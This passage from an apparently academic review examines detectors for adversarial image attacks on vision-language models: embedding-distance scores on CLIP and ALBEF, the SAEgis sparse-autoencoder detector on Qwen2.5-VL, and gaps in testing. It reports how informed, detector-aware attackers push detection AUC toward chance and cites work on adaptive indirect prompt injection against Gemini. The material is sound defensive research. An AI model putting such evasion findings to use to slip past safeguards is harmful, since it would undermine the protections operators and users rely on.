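where $z$ is the clean embedding, Σ the clean covariance matrix, $I$ the identity matrix and λ a positive constant. Take two directions with variances of 4 and 0.01, and set λ to 1. The formula multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 and the second by 0.99, so (2, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.099). The rarely used direction now holds 5.8% of the squared length instead of 0.2%. Yet if the manifold is the line along the first direction, the embedding is no further from it than before, unless the model rescales the embedding to its original length.

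The main theorem states that if adversarial embeddings are more than three times as far from the manifold as clean ones can be, they are also further, on average, from randomly chosen clean embeddings than clean embeddings are. Being further from the manifold doesn't guarantee this by itself, because a point just above the middle of a long line is closer, on average, to the points on the line than either end of the line is.

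The measurements are more convincing than the proofs. In tests on CLIP with ImageNet photographs, adversarial embeddings had more of their energy in the directions where clean embeddings have the least. Reconstructing them from the ten directions where clean embeddings have the most energy also left larger errors. However, the clean and adversarial distributions differed most along the top 20 or so of these high-energy directions, so the attacks moved embeddings along the manifold as well as away from it. These results support the feature-density claim for these models and attacks but don't test the pixel-space claim.

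The table gives the AUC on ImageNet as a percentage for attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The confidence score is based on how clearly CLIP or ALBEF matches an image to one class name.

| Score | CLIP, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 86.1 | 92.2 | 63.0 |
| LID | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.8 |
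| Nearest neighbours | 99.7 | 98.6 | 51.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6 | 99.9 | 81.4 |
| Kernel density | 98.7 | 96.8 | 66.8 |

The same scores detect adversarial inputs far better on CLIP than on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One reason may be that the attacks on CLIP targeted the embedding itself, which could push it well outside the region of clean embeddings. When the attack targeted ALBEF's joint embedding, the nearest-neighbour score did little better than chance. That score uses only the image embedding, which an attack on the joint embedding does not need to change as much.

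Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested the detector against informed attackers, who knew everything except which clean images it used for comparison. The AUC of the nearest-neighbour score, which was almost 100% in the CLIP tests, fell to between 50% and 74% in searches that match images with captions. The AUC of LID ranged from 32% to 95%. The paper describes the detector as robust, but these figures fit the earlier pattern, in which an informed attacker removes most of a distance score's advantage.

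The higher LID figures may also overstate the detector's performance. On one dataset, its AUC against attacks on ALBEF's joint embedding rose from 74% to 90% when the attacker took the detector into account. As with MeetSafe, this suggests that the detector-aware attack was weak, although a change in the number of comparison images may explain part of the rise.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

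*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector that looks for particular patterns inside a model instead of measuring distance. The model is Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images. It represents each small part of an image as a token. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to express the model's activations for each image token as a combination of 64 features from a list of 32,768. These features often correspond to recognizable patterns, such as a texture or an object.

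The method compares 800 clean images with 100 adversarial ones and selects the 256 features whose activity rises most under attack. For a new image, it calculates the average number of these features active per token. The threshold is set using only a separate set of 100 clean images, so that 98% of them score at or below it, for a target false positive rate of 2%.

With three layers combined, SAEgis caught an average of 97% of adversarial images when the training and test images came from the same dataset. When its features were chosen using an attack from 2023, it still caught at least 90% of the images from two stronger attacks from 2025.

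The 2% target for false alarms didn't hold when the type of image changed, because a threshold set on clean images controls false alarms only if later images resemble them. After calibration on medical images, SAEgis caught every ordinary photograph altered by one of the newer attacks, but its precision was only 81.9%. Since the test had 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, it must have rejected 22 of the clean ones.

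The earliest layer was the most reliable single layer against new attacks, which suggests that SAEgis relies partly on fine texture. PixelDefend's likelihood appeared to respond to similar irregularities. The autoencoder's reconstruction error, a more direct measure of departure from normal activations, hardly differed between clean and adversarial images. MagNet's reconstruction error had failed in the same way against small changes on CIFAR-10.

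SAEgis also provides only weak evidence about Gorton and Lewis's idea that adversarial inputs activate many interfering features at once. Its autoencoder allows 64 active features per token for every image, so an attack can change which features are active but can't increase their number.

### Tests still missing

The SAEgis experiments cover only attackers who ignore the detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers might design suffixes that shift entropy less. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that small adaptations defeated many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks on Google's Gemini models.

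The main GeoDetect and SAEgis tests also contain only clean and adversarial images, without the noisy controls that Feinman and colleagues used in 2017. A detector that responds to fine texture might reject photographs that are merely grainy or heavily compressed.

Text has no counterpart yet to the concentric spheres or FONTS, where researchers knew the manifold exactly. Fluent attacks come closest to on-manifold adversarial examples, but low perplexity only means that one language model predicts the text well. An artificial language with a known grammar would allow a stricter test, because researchers could check whether each altered sentence obeys the grammar.
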